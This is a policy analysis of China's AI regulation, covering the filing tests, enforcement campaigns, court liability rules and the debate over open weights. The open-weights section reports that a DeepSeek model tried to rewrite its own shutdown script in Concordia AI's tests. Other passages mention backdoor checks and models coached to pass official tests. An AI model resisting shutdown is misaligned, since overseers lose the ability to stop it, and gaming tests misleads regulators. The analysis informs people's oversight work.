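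The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week. The list must include at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 keywords. The developer can choose the rest, none of which has to concern weapons or hacking.

The developer writes three banks of questions to test the finished model and updates them monthly. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and revolutionary heroes as well as gender and health. A model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive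 would therefore score badly on the third bank.

### An imaginary chatbot takes the test

Suppose a company has built a text chatbot called Lychee and wants to do only the minimum. It prepares banks of 2,000, 500 and 500 questions and draws the smallest samples the standard allows.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the answers | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
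| Software judges the answers | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions Lychee should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions Lychee should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

Lychee answers 2,600 questions and can fail up to 230 of them and still pass. Both samples of 1,000 come from the same bank of 2,000, so about 500 questions will probably appear in both, leaving roughly 2,100 different ones. The bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, but the company only has to use 1,000 of them in each test. Some press reports mistake the bank's minimum size for the length of the exam.

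The 90% mark applies to what the model writes before any filtering. In the finished product, a filter should catch many of the bad answers that the 10% failure rate allows. The standard also requires companies to screen what users type and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material.

The pass marks apply to each test as a whole, so Lychee could do very badly on one risk and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about promoting terrorism, around 25 will appear in a random sample of 1,000. Lychee could fail all 25 and still be allowed 75 more failures. In the refusal test, the bank needs only 20 questions on the subject, of which about 12 would appear in the sample. Lychee could answer all 12 and stay within its limit of 15. It would then pass both tests with no protection against terrorist propaganda, as long as it did well on the other risks.

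A model that only just meets the standard would probably fail the provincial office's own tests. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says these offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

Passing more political questions would not make Lychee safe in other ways. Suppose it can help someone grow a dangerous virus by explaining the steps in a neutral, scientific tone. Its answer contains no slogans or insults and may contain no blocked keywords. The company does not have to include any such question in its banks. Someone without training in biology could not tell whether the instructions would work, and so might mark the answer as acceptable.

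A pass mark of 90% is also wrong for this kind of danger. If one answer in a thousand is offensive, the harm is limited and the company can fix the problem later. But a single answer that gives a capable person the missing step towards a biological weapon may be enough for them to build one, even if only one answer in a thousand does so.

The tests also don't show what Lychee would do over a long conversation or with access to other software. Bit Wise points out that the 2024 draft relied on simple questions and answers and did not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The final standard goes slightly further. It gives a bank of questions that could cause the model to produce risky output as an example of a measure developers may adopt, but "risky" still refers to the same 31 risks.

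### The missing frontier risks

According to the list's title, all 31 risks concern "training data and generated content", but a few of the commercial ones, such as using algorithms to compete unfairly, are about how a company behaves. The list does not mention loss of control or help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

Some of the broader items could cover part of this. An official could treat instructions for a chemical weapon as endangering national security, as endangering someone's health, or as "other content prohibited by laws". A developer could write questions about weapons under any of these headings, but the standard doesn't require it to, and 20 questions about self-harm would meet the minimum for the item on health.

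The standard's forerunner, TC260-003, did mention frontier risks. TC260 released it in February 2024, and CSET translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). One sentence told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that someone could use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for any of these dangers, and its list of 31 risks was almost the same as the current standard's. Even so, a provincial official could have pointed to the sentence and asked what a developer had done about it.

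The draft national standard that TC260 published in May 2024 omitted the sentence, and so did the final version. The authorities issued the final version on 25 April 2025, the same day as the Politburo study session where Xi called for early warning of AI risks.

TC260 removed the warning about frontier risks from the standard, the document that matters most in filing, as the leadership's interest in those risks grew. The drafters may have had a sensible reason, since a standard is a poor place for a warning that nobody can test. TC260 has since described the risks in much more detail in its AI Safety Governance Framework, but developers do not have to assess their models against the framework when they apply to the CAC.

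The national standard has a higher status than TC260-003, but it is weaker in some ways. TC260-003 made the list of risks an obligatory part of the text, while the new standard labels it "for reference". Most of the test numbers are in another appendix with the same label, though the 90% pass mark and the 5% rule for data sources are in the main text. The new standard also omits TC260-003's requirement for three signatures on a company's in-house assessment, including those of its legal representative and the person in charge of the safety assessment.

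On the other hand, the standard adds a duty to check models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Backdoors are a technical risk unrelated to political content. This duty is probably the closest the standard comes to the "controllable" half of "safe and controllable".

### Two public lists

Each procedure produces its own public list, and people often confuse the two totals. The algorithm registry is much longer. By November 2025 it had 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations, according to Pi and colleagues. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20%. About three-quarters of the organisations had filed just one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19.

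DeepSeek had two entries. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous abroad. The number of entries is therefore a poor indicator of how advanced a developer's models are.

The second list covers generative AI services that have completed large-model filing. It had 302 services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. By 31 March 2025 it had 346, including DeepSeek, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of that year. By 31 October 2026 the CAC counted 1,245. It separately counts another 955 applications that run on listed models and go through a lighter local registration.

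The pace of filing has picked up during 2026. In January and February, 48 services completed filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. In September and October, 133 did, or more than two a day.

These totals are not a count of Chinese models. Qian found that both lists generally track model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry even though they are quite different models. Some local governments also pay companies to file, which probably inflates the totals.

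### What officials can verify

Officials can check a model's answers fairly well. They have an account that bypasses the filter, they can ask their own questions, and CAC staff have years of experience recognising content the Party dislikes. If a model criticises Xi, its developer is unlikely to be able to hide this from them for long.

The company's own test results are weaker evidence. The developer writes the questions, runs the tests and judges the answers. It can hire an outside assessor, but almost nobody does, according to industry insiders cited by Bit Wise. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model, but it has no rule to keep those questions out of the final test. A model will naturally do well on questions that were used to improve it.

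TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies to bypass the 2,000-question Chinese* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some companies now pay agencies to prepare their chatbots for the official tests. For political content, the result may still be what the CAC wants, because a chatbot that has learned to avoid a subject in the test will usually avoid it with customers. Such preparation would be a more serious problem for a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model could learn to refuse the test questions and still help someone who phrased the request differently.

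Claims about training data are the hardest to check. A frontier model is trained on far more text than a provincial office could read, and the standard relies mostly on inspecting the company's own records. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property were difficult to enforce. A technology worker in Beijing, writing under the pseudonym L-Squared, argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, though they relied on public documents and could not observe officials at work.

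Updates are another weak point. The standard tells companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define the word. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to the filing of just one service, though Chinese developers were frequently releasing new versions. Companies may report updates to the CAC's provincial offices without any public record. But if the notice reflects what they report, a much more capable model can operate under a filing number the CAC granted to a weaker one.

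Staff time probably limits all of these checks. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting the full review to high-risk models. That August the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and reduce costs for companies. The CAC had accepted 190 models by then, fewer than a sixth of the latest total. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and change their models often.

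### A licence in practice

Scholars disagree about whether a system like this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, an expert on Chinese AI policy, cited lawyers who observed that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. But Sheehan found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

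Distinguishing the two procedures resolves part of the disagreement. Algorithm filing is a form of registration, in which officials check the paperwork and the original rule lets a company file after launch. Large-model filing is in effect a licence, because officials get access to the model before launch, test it, ask for changes and can keep it off the Chinese market until they are satisfied. The main difference from an ordinary licence is that the company doesn't know exactly what it has to do to get approval.

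Both procedures also give regulators information. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the registry as a repository of information on how companies train their algorithms. From these files, the CAC can see who is building what, where their data comes from and which products are spreading fastest. The public learns very little, so independent researchers cannot check whether the CAC has missed something. Britain's register of government algorithms has much more detailed entries that anyone can search, but no regulator checks them or can block a system.

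For frontier risks, the information the CAC collects through filing may be more useful than its power to refuse a filing. If a dangerous capability appeared, the CAC could quickly find the right people because it would already know which companies train the strongest models and who is responsible for them. But under the published requirements, companies do not have to submit results of tests for such capabilities, so the CAC would have to request them separately.

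The CAC has also added new subjects to filing without building a new system. In 2025 it added the rules on labelling AI-generated content. The services that completed filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on phones and one designed for human-like companionship. The CAC could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks in the same way if it found people able to judge the answers.

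## What local authorities change and what they enforce

The provincial cyberspace offices that handle filing belong to governments that also want AI companies to grow. Leaders in Hangzhou or Shenzhen advance by delivering jobs, tax revenue and a reputation for innovation, and public unrest can end their careers. A national AI rule may help with some of these goals and hurt others, so the same officials can apply one part strictly and another loosely.

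### Why a province may read a rule its own way

When DeepSeek succeeds, Hangzhou gains engineers, investors, taxes and publicity. If a DeepSeek model helped someone make a weapon, the victims could be anywhere in the world. Local officials therefore get a large share of the benefits of a fast release and carry little of the risk. They are more exposed on political content, because anyone can take a screenshot of a chatbot insulting Xi, and Beijing would know which province had let it through. So a provincial office has good reason to be stricter than the national standard on politics, but not much reason to ask developers about pathogens.

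Local governments also put money into the industry they supervise. In a 2026 notice, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission invited AI developers operating in the city to apply for vouchers that help pay for rented computing power, access to other companies' models, and training data. Some local governments also own shares in AI companies. Zhongguancun Science City, an investment company belonging to Beijing's Haidian district, led a funding round for Z.ai in 2024.

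Local authorities are also customers of the developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China and National Development and Reform Commission's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) encourage government offices to use AI for drafting documents, answering the public's questions and similar work. For such general uses, offices should adopt only models that have completed filing. Provinces may run a model centrally for the governments below them, and counties should normally use that model instead of building their own. A developer that completes filing can therefore gain access to a whole province's public sector, and a province that relies on one company's model for its paperwork would find it awkward to suspend that company.

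Provinces still cannot ignore Beijing. The CAC makes the final decision on large-model filing, which limits how lenient a province can be. Local officials have more freedom over things that Beijing doesn't review case by case, such as products built on filed models, routine inspections and the choice between a quiet warning and a penalty.

### Local registration

A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model, such as a tutoring app that sends pupils' questions to Alibaba's Qwen, can usually register the product with its local cyberspace office instead of going through large-model filing. Pi and colleagues describe registration as a streamlined procedure that gives officials a record for supervision without requiring their substantive approval in advance.

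This lighter route has grown much faster than the full one. China had 105 locally registered products at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. By the end of October 2026, that number had increased ninefold, while the number of filed services had roughly quadrupled. Registered products rose from about a quarter of the combined total to more than two-fifths over the same period.

The lighter check makes sense for a product that only passes text to and from the model, since officials have already tested the model. It makes less sense if the company lets the model run code, send email and spend money, because that agent may be much riskier than the chatbot that went through filing, even though both use the same model. The local office is the only authority that looks at the agent before users get it, and it may not look closely.

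Comparable provincial figures are scarce. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the city's cyberspace office counted 82 large models and 87 applications in June 2025. These are presumably Shanghai's filed models and registered products. If so, the city had a little under a quarter of the country's filed models, which already numbered 346 at the end of March.

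### Four provinces compared

Shanghai and Shenzhen passed their own AI regulations in 2022, a year before the Interim Measures, and both put the word "promote" in the title. Shanghai's regulation lets city departments draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish. Shenzhen's allows companies to try out low-risk AI products that no national or local standard covers yet. Neither city can cancel a national duty, but officials can take local rules like these as a sign that their superiors will forgive some leniency.

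In a September 2026 notice, the CAC described what four provincial offices had done during its latest campaign against misuse of AI (新华网 [Xinhua], *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, 2026). The table lists these actions alongside examples of the help that companies get.

| Province | Help for AI companies | Work in the 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | A 2023 city plan for general-purpose AI, with a trial of "inclusive and prudent" supervision | Had platforms upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned content |
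| Shanghai | Vouchers for computing power, models and data | Had platforms inspect themselves; published an information pack for the public |
| Guangdong | Guangzhou's step-by-step filing guide; Shenzhen's registration subsidy | Called the main platforms to a meeting; followed up individually on apps that broke rules |
| Zhejiang | Individual compliance advice for major platforms | Gave that advice; punished a number of AI apps with serious problems |

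Zhejiang's approach is the most interesting of the four, because the province is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its office held what the notice calls "one company, one policy" consultations, and the word it uses for "consultation" is one for a doctor questioning a patient. This could be good supervision, since a regulator who knows a company's systems can give better advice than one who sends every company the same checklist. But an office that has helped design a company's controls will find it harder to declare them inadequate later. The notice doesn't say which platforms got the advice or what changed.

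It also doesn't help much with speed. Provinces don't seem to publish comparable figures on how long applicants wait or how many they turn away, so claims that one province is the easiest place to file rest mostly on what consultants and lawyers say. In the four summaries, the CAC is also praising its own local offices, and all four describe work on content.

### Paying companies to register

Several local governments offer companies money for registering algorithms, according to Pi and colleagues, who give the example of Shenzhen, which offers up to 1 million yuan for each one. They use "registration" for all the procedures, so it is unclear whether companies get the money for algorithm filing, which is mostly paperwork, or for the much harder large-model filing.

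If a company can earn the subsidy through paperwork, it has a reason to register one system as several algorithms. Even if Tencent received the maximum rate for all 33 of its entries in the algorithm registry, the money would be negligible for a company of its size, but 1 million yuan could pay several salaries at a start-up. The subsidy is therefore most likely to change the behaviour of small companies, which do not train frontier models.

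There is a reasonable case for subsidizing registration. Preparing question banks and keyword lists costs money, and a start-up that can't afford it may launch without registering. A subsidy gets that company into the registry, where the CAC can at least find it. Pi and colleagues see the payments as evidence that registration is a tool of industrial policy as well as regulation.

Shenzhen pays for successful registrations, which creates a conflict of interest. Registration exists partly so that officials can reject applications, but a government that has budgeted for successful ones, and will probably boast about their number, wants them approved. The bureau that pays the subsidy is not necessarily the office that checks the application, but both have the same bosses. Beijing's decision on large-model filings provides some protection. Local registration has no such second check, so a subsidy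 there would do more damage. Shenzhen could avoid most of the problem by paying for an independent test of the model, whatever the test found.

### Labels and campaigns

Enforcement against AI misuse since 2025 has concentrated on what people publish. The most specific duties come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and a mandatory standard, both in force since 1 September 2025. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains that the rules require both explicit and implicit labels. An explicit label is one people can notice, such as a line of text on a video, and it should normally stay with a file that a user downloads or copies. Implicit labels are stored in the file's metadata, where software can read them and trace the content to the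 service that made it. Platforms that distribute content must also check for this metadata and warn users when they detect or suspect that content is AI-generated.

An inspector can check the labelling duty in minutes by generating a video, downloading it and looking for the label, so it is easier to enforce than most of what the centre has asked for on AI.

The CAC started its first national campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, before the labelling rules took effect. TechNode reports the results in Shanghai, where officials looked for six types of violation, including apps that digitally undress people, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. By June, platforms there had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, and had penalised more than 1,400 accounts.

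In 2026 the actions came more often:

- In January, the broadcasting regulator began a one-month drive against AI-altered versions of television dramas and of stories about revolutionary heroes. Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos, and nearly 29,000 by the end of March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026).
- On 12 February, the CAC published a batch of cases about unlabelled AI content, which Digital Policy Alert recorded.
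- In March, the CAC reported that six platforms had removed over 37,000 videos and suspended over 3,400 accounts in a month. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) notes that the total includes staged scenes and disguised marketing as well as AI content.
- On 28 April, the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products.
- On 30 April, it launched a four-month campaign against "disorder" in AI applications.

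The totals are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) says that people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. By comparison, 37,000 videos in a month is tiny. Some labelling figures are not about AI. In July the CAC announced that platforms had removed 241,000 short videos for labelling violations, but the cases in the notice, which TMTPost reproduced, involve people acting out fake family quarrels and charity appeals.

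### The ByteDance case

The April action is the clearest known penalty against a major AI developer under the labelling rules. CAC inspections had found that three ByteDance products did not label AI content effectively: Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), Maoxiang (an app for chatting with virtual characters) and Jimeng (an image and video generator). MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026) reports that the CAC in Beijing then had local offices summon the operators.

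The CAC said the products had violated the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the local offices ordered the operators to fix the problem, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel". The public accounts mention no fine on the company. For a firm of ByteDance's size, the embarrassment and the consequences for individual managers probably mattered more than a fine would have.

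### What the 2026 campaign asked of developers

The four-month campaign dealt more directly with the models than earlier campaigns had. Its first phase covered failure to file large models, weak security review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and poor labelling, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) likewise lists checks on models' registration, safety review mechanisms and training datasets. An inspector examining a developer's safety review could ask whether it includes dangerous capabilities, but the campaign's announced aims did not require this.

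The CAC announced the results of this phase on 6 July. The headline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026) describes them as "involving" Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax. CAC notices often name large companies because they cooperated, so "involving" does not necessarily mean that all five were punished.

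The second-phase notice praises the platforms behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie for reviewing their raw training text more strictly, restricting banned output and labelling AI content. *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), from the Guangdong outlet 羊城派, describes the same companies as being told to inspect themselves and get better at blocking content harmful to minors. Both accounts may be right, since Chinese companies commonly "respond actively" to instructions they can't refuse. Either way, leading developers came under pressure to change how they build and run models, but received no formal penalty.

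By 2 September, officials and platforms had removed more than 5.6 million items, acted against 49,000 accounts and dealt with 2,400 websites and apps. The notice describes seven types of case. Six are about people who used AI for purposes such as making fake disaster footage, impersonating celebrities, rewriting classic novels and running large numbers of fake accounts. Only the seventh is about AI products. It covers little-known apps, their names partly concealed by the CAC, whose chatbots had produced pornography or other content harmful to children.

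Sorting the known cases by breach makes the pattern plain.

| Type of breach | Who faced action | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI content | ByteDance; many individual accounts | Summonses, correction orders, warnings and penalties for staff; videos removed and accounts suspended |
| Disinformation, impersonation, violent or vulgar content | Mostly users of video and social media platforms | Posts removed, accounts penalised |
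| Sexual content or harm to minors in AI products | Little-known AI apps | Warnings, fines, removal or closure for those that refused to correct the problem |
| Banned tools and unregistered services | AI agents on platforms in Shanghai | About 2,700 agents removed |
| Missing filings, weak security review, unsafe training data | Targets of the first phase in 2026 | Unclear for the large developers named |
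| Help with weapons or serious cyberattacks; loss of control | No known case | None |

### How much a fine can hurt

The labelling rules, like the Interim Measures, leave fines to older laws. The CAC's 2023 draft of the Interim Measures included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final text dropped it. Under the revised Cybersecurity Law, the maximum fine for failing to deal with prohibited content is 10 million yuan, which applies only when the consequences are especially serious.

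The maximum fine is 10 million yuan. Alibaba took in that much roughly every five minutes in the year to March 2025, when its revenue was about 996 billion yuan. For Z.ai, which had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024, the fine would have been more than 3% of that year's revenue.

The law on personal information allows much larger fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. For Alibaba, 5% would be about 50 billion yuan. In 2022, the CAC used its data powers to fine the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan. By contrast, no rule imposes a fine on a developer for failing to test whether its model can help with a biological attack.

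Time offline can cost a developer more than any of these fines except the largest. Regulators can suspend a service or have app stores remove it, and Chinese developers compete so closely that a few weeks offline could drive users to competitors. But this is also the penalty that officials in the developer's home province have most reason to avoid imposing, because they would give up some of the growth they are supposed to deliver.

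### The Supreme People's Court on liability

People harmed by AI can also sue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first systematic guidance on such cases, the 24-article *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (roughly, "Opinions on the lawful handling of disputes involving AI"). It guides judges in applying existing laws, such as the Civil Code, and does not create a new AI law.

Under Article 3, a developer is liable only if it was at fault, unless a law specifically provides for liability without fault or for a presumption of fault. Judges should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how large and widespread the potential risk was. They should also weigh what the developer did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the outcome.

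Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person. Under Article 7, the victim first notifies the provider, with some evidence and proof of identity. The provider is liable if it then fails to take prompt action, such as stopping the model from repeating the claim. A user who deliberately tricks a chatbot into defaming someone is also liable. Under liability without fault, by contrast, the provider would pay simply because its product caused the harm.

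The court's research director, Zhou Jiahai, defended this approach in remarks reported by 程 (2026) in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. He said that providers can't know in advance what users will type, and that models produce too much text for anyone to predict and review every answer. The approach is more lenient than Article 9 of the Interim Measures, which treats providers as the producers of whatever their models generate.

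Courts place some heavier duties on developers. In copyright cases, the claimant must show that the AI produced the content and that it closely resembles the original. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs, as Liu Yan (刘言, 2026) reports in China Youth Daily. If a party holds relevant records and refuses to produce them without good reason, the court can accept the other side's account of what they contain. This gives developers a reason to keep good records, which would also be useful for safety.

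The opinion treats physical products differently. A self-driving car falls under product liability, where the main issue is whether the product was defective. Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮, 2026), a legal scholar writing in Legal Daily, explains that such products act directly on people and property, while generative AI mainly produces information and does not directly cause physical injury. This distinction works for defamation but works poorly for a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, because the information itself is dangerous. Such a model would fall under the more lenient default, and a notice from the victims would come far too late to prevent the harm.

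A judge could still find a developer at fault in that case. If other developers routinely tested whether their models could help with biological weapons and one did not, a judge could find that it had neglected a serious risk it was technically able to reduce. The factors listed in Article 3 give a claimant a decent basis for this argument. But liability based on fault can also discourage testing, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, while one that never tested can say it didn't know. Which effect is stronger will depend on how judges treat deliberate ignorance, and they have not yet faced a case like this. A catastrophe would also cause far more damage than most developers could pay for.

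Open-source developers have some protection from liability. According to the court's newspaper, People's Court Daily (2026), judges may find a developer not liable if it provided code modules free of charge as open source and publicly explained their functions and safety risks. It is unclear whether a complete set of model weights counts as a "code module". The condition is still useful, because a developer that wants the exemption has to look for risks in order to disclose them properly.

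The drafting history suggests that some senior judges wanted more from developers. People's Court Daily quotes a view from the court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, that judges should restrain developers' urge for profit and get them to take more responsibility for safety. The court also introduced the opinion with Xi's line from Shanghai about improving measures against loss of control. Its summary of the 24 articles covers face-swapping, privacy, price discrimination, self-driving cars and patents, but includes no rule specifically about loss of control. This is partly because courts settle disputes after someone has been harmed.

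### No public penalty over frontier risks

No Chinese authority is publicly known to have punished a developer for failing to test for frontier risks or for releasing a model that posed them. The simplest explanation is that no binding rule clearly requires such tests. The lack of cases is therefore only weak evidence that officials don't care, and it doesn't indicate that the models are safe.

Officials could also have acted in private. The CAC publishes only some of its cases, often with names partly hidden, and a public notice that a particular model gives good advice on nerve agents would alert people who might misuse it. The police or the Ministry of State Security would have even more reason to keep quiet. China has so few frontier developers that regulators can raise a concern by phone, and a company that delayed a release as a result would have no reason to announce it.

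A secret penalty can't deter other companies, though, unless they hear about it. Word may travel among a handful of companies whose engineers know each other, but a compliance manager needs firmer evidence than a rumour to justify a budget. In the public record, that manager can find examples of officials acting on missing labels and pornographic chatbots, but none of officials acting on a missing test for biological weapons.

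## Models the rules do not reach: unreleased systems and open weights

The main rule on generative AI applies to services, and a developer can do a lot with a model without offering it as a service. Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China". It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

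Whether the measures apply depends on who receives a model's output. A company that sells only an application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model, is still covered because Article 22 counts that as providing a service. The measures also cover foreign services that reach Chinese users, and Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies block those that break the rules. But a company that trains a model and never launches it is not a "provider", so nearly all the duties in the measures, including those on training data, do not apply to it.

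### One model, four uses

Suppose the company behind Lychee, the imaginary chatbot in the filing test, trains a far stronger model. General cybersecurity and data laws apply whatever the company does next, and the 2026 ethics review may apply too. The remaining duties depend on how the company uses the model.

| What the company does | Duties under the Interim Measures | Export controls proposed in October 2026 |
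|---|---|---|
| Lets its own engineers use the model | None | None while the technology stays in China |
| Posts the weights on a foreign site | None that clearly apply to the upload | Automatic licence, if the technology is on the restricted list |
| Sells access only to customers abroad | None | None for access through an API, app or website |
| Offers a chatbot to the public in China | Security assessment, filing, and duties on content and training data | None |

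Uploading the weights is the least certain case. Weights generate nothing until someone runs them, so the company that posts them is not obviously providing a service. If a Chinese start-up downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them, the start-up becomes the provider. Article 7 then requires it to use a base model from a lawful source, but that requirement does not cover the model's capabilities.

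In practice, most frontier models eventually reach the CAC because leading developers usually want Chinese customers too. The test account bypasses the content filter, so it shows officials roughly what a downloader would get, but not what the model will do after someone retrains it.

A rule about public services covers most of the danger from political content, because a forbidden answer does little harm until someone reads it. But frontier risks don't depend on a public launch. Months before a company applies to file a model, the model could damage the company's systems while writing and running code there, or a thief could copy its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out that after an open release, nobody can recall the weights and users can get around the built-in safeguards by retraining the model.

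The safeguards around a hosted service also do not apply when someone runs the weights themselves. In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute warned that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before people can use today's frontier hacking abilities without such safeguards (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026).

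### The Chinese case for open weights

Concordia AI titled a September 2026 analysis *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?* Chinese scholars have been debating that question for some time, and most begin with the benefits. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) draws on these scholars' articles and on a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May.

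One benefit is influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that countries that adopt China's open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". The models have certainly spread, with developers having built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

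Open weights also help China cope with its shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. If Chinese companies publish their weights, developers elsewhere can improve them on their own hardware, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run the models.

The national defence argument for open weights is that a ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline, train it on classified data and keep using it whatever the supplier does. Zhang and his co-author Xu Lei point out that a closed Chinese model would keep data in the country and under Chinese oversight, but its owner could still cut off the service. At the roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

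This is a good argument for giving the army the weights but a weaker one for publishing them, because Alibaba could give a ministry a copy under contract without posting it publicly. The case for publication has to rest mainly on the other benefits, which are commercial and diplomatic.

Gu also acknowledged the main risk, that neither the developer nor the regulator can track the files once people have modified and shared them. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that this matters little for the largest models, because few people have the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has that computing power, already has better models.

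The engineer's point applies more to mass use than to a single serious attack. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Stored at four bits each, the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is far too much for a home computer, but a couple of rented AI servers could hold it. Someone who wants help with one pathogen doesn't need the capacity to serve many users.

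### Proposals for tiers

Few Chinese scholars in this debate want to ban open weights. Several, including Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the rival draft AI laws, favour rules that get stricter as models become more sensitive. At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file it with regulators.
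- Frontier or strategic technology would go through a security assessment and real export controls.
- Developers would normally not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within a tightly controlled group.

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining this logic to a general audience. In September, TC260's Framework 3.0 called for stronger safety management of open-source models. But Chen left open the hardest part, deciding which tier a new model belongs in, because his categories refer to strategic importance rather than any test result.

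Huang Li, whose research is supported by a major state social science grant, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that people could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could help them find software vulnerabilities. The first criterion is narrow enough to be useful, but the second would probably cover every strong coding model. RANE, a risk analysis firm, described Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

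Developers have begun to make such distinctions themselves. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy with three tiers of its own. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It can publish a model weaker than the best open one. If a model matches or beats the best open one, DeepSeek must do more analysis and mitigation and specifically approve the release. If a model is at the global frontier, DeepSeek won't publish the weights without documented evidence of a safety margin. It will also test candidates for open release with the safeguards of its hosted service removed, because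 outside users will run them that way.

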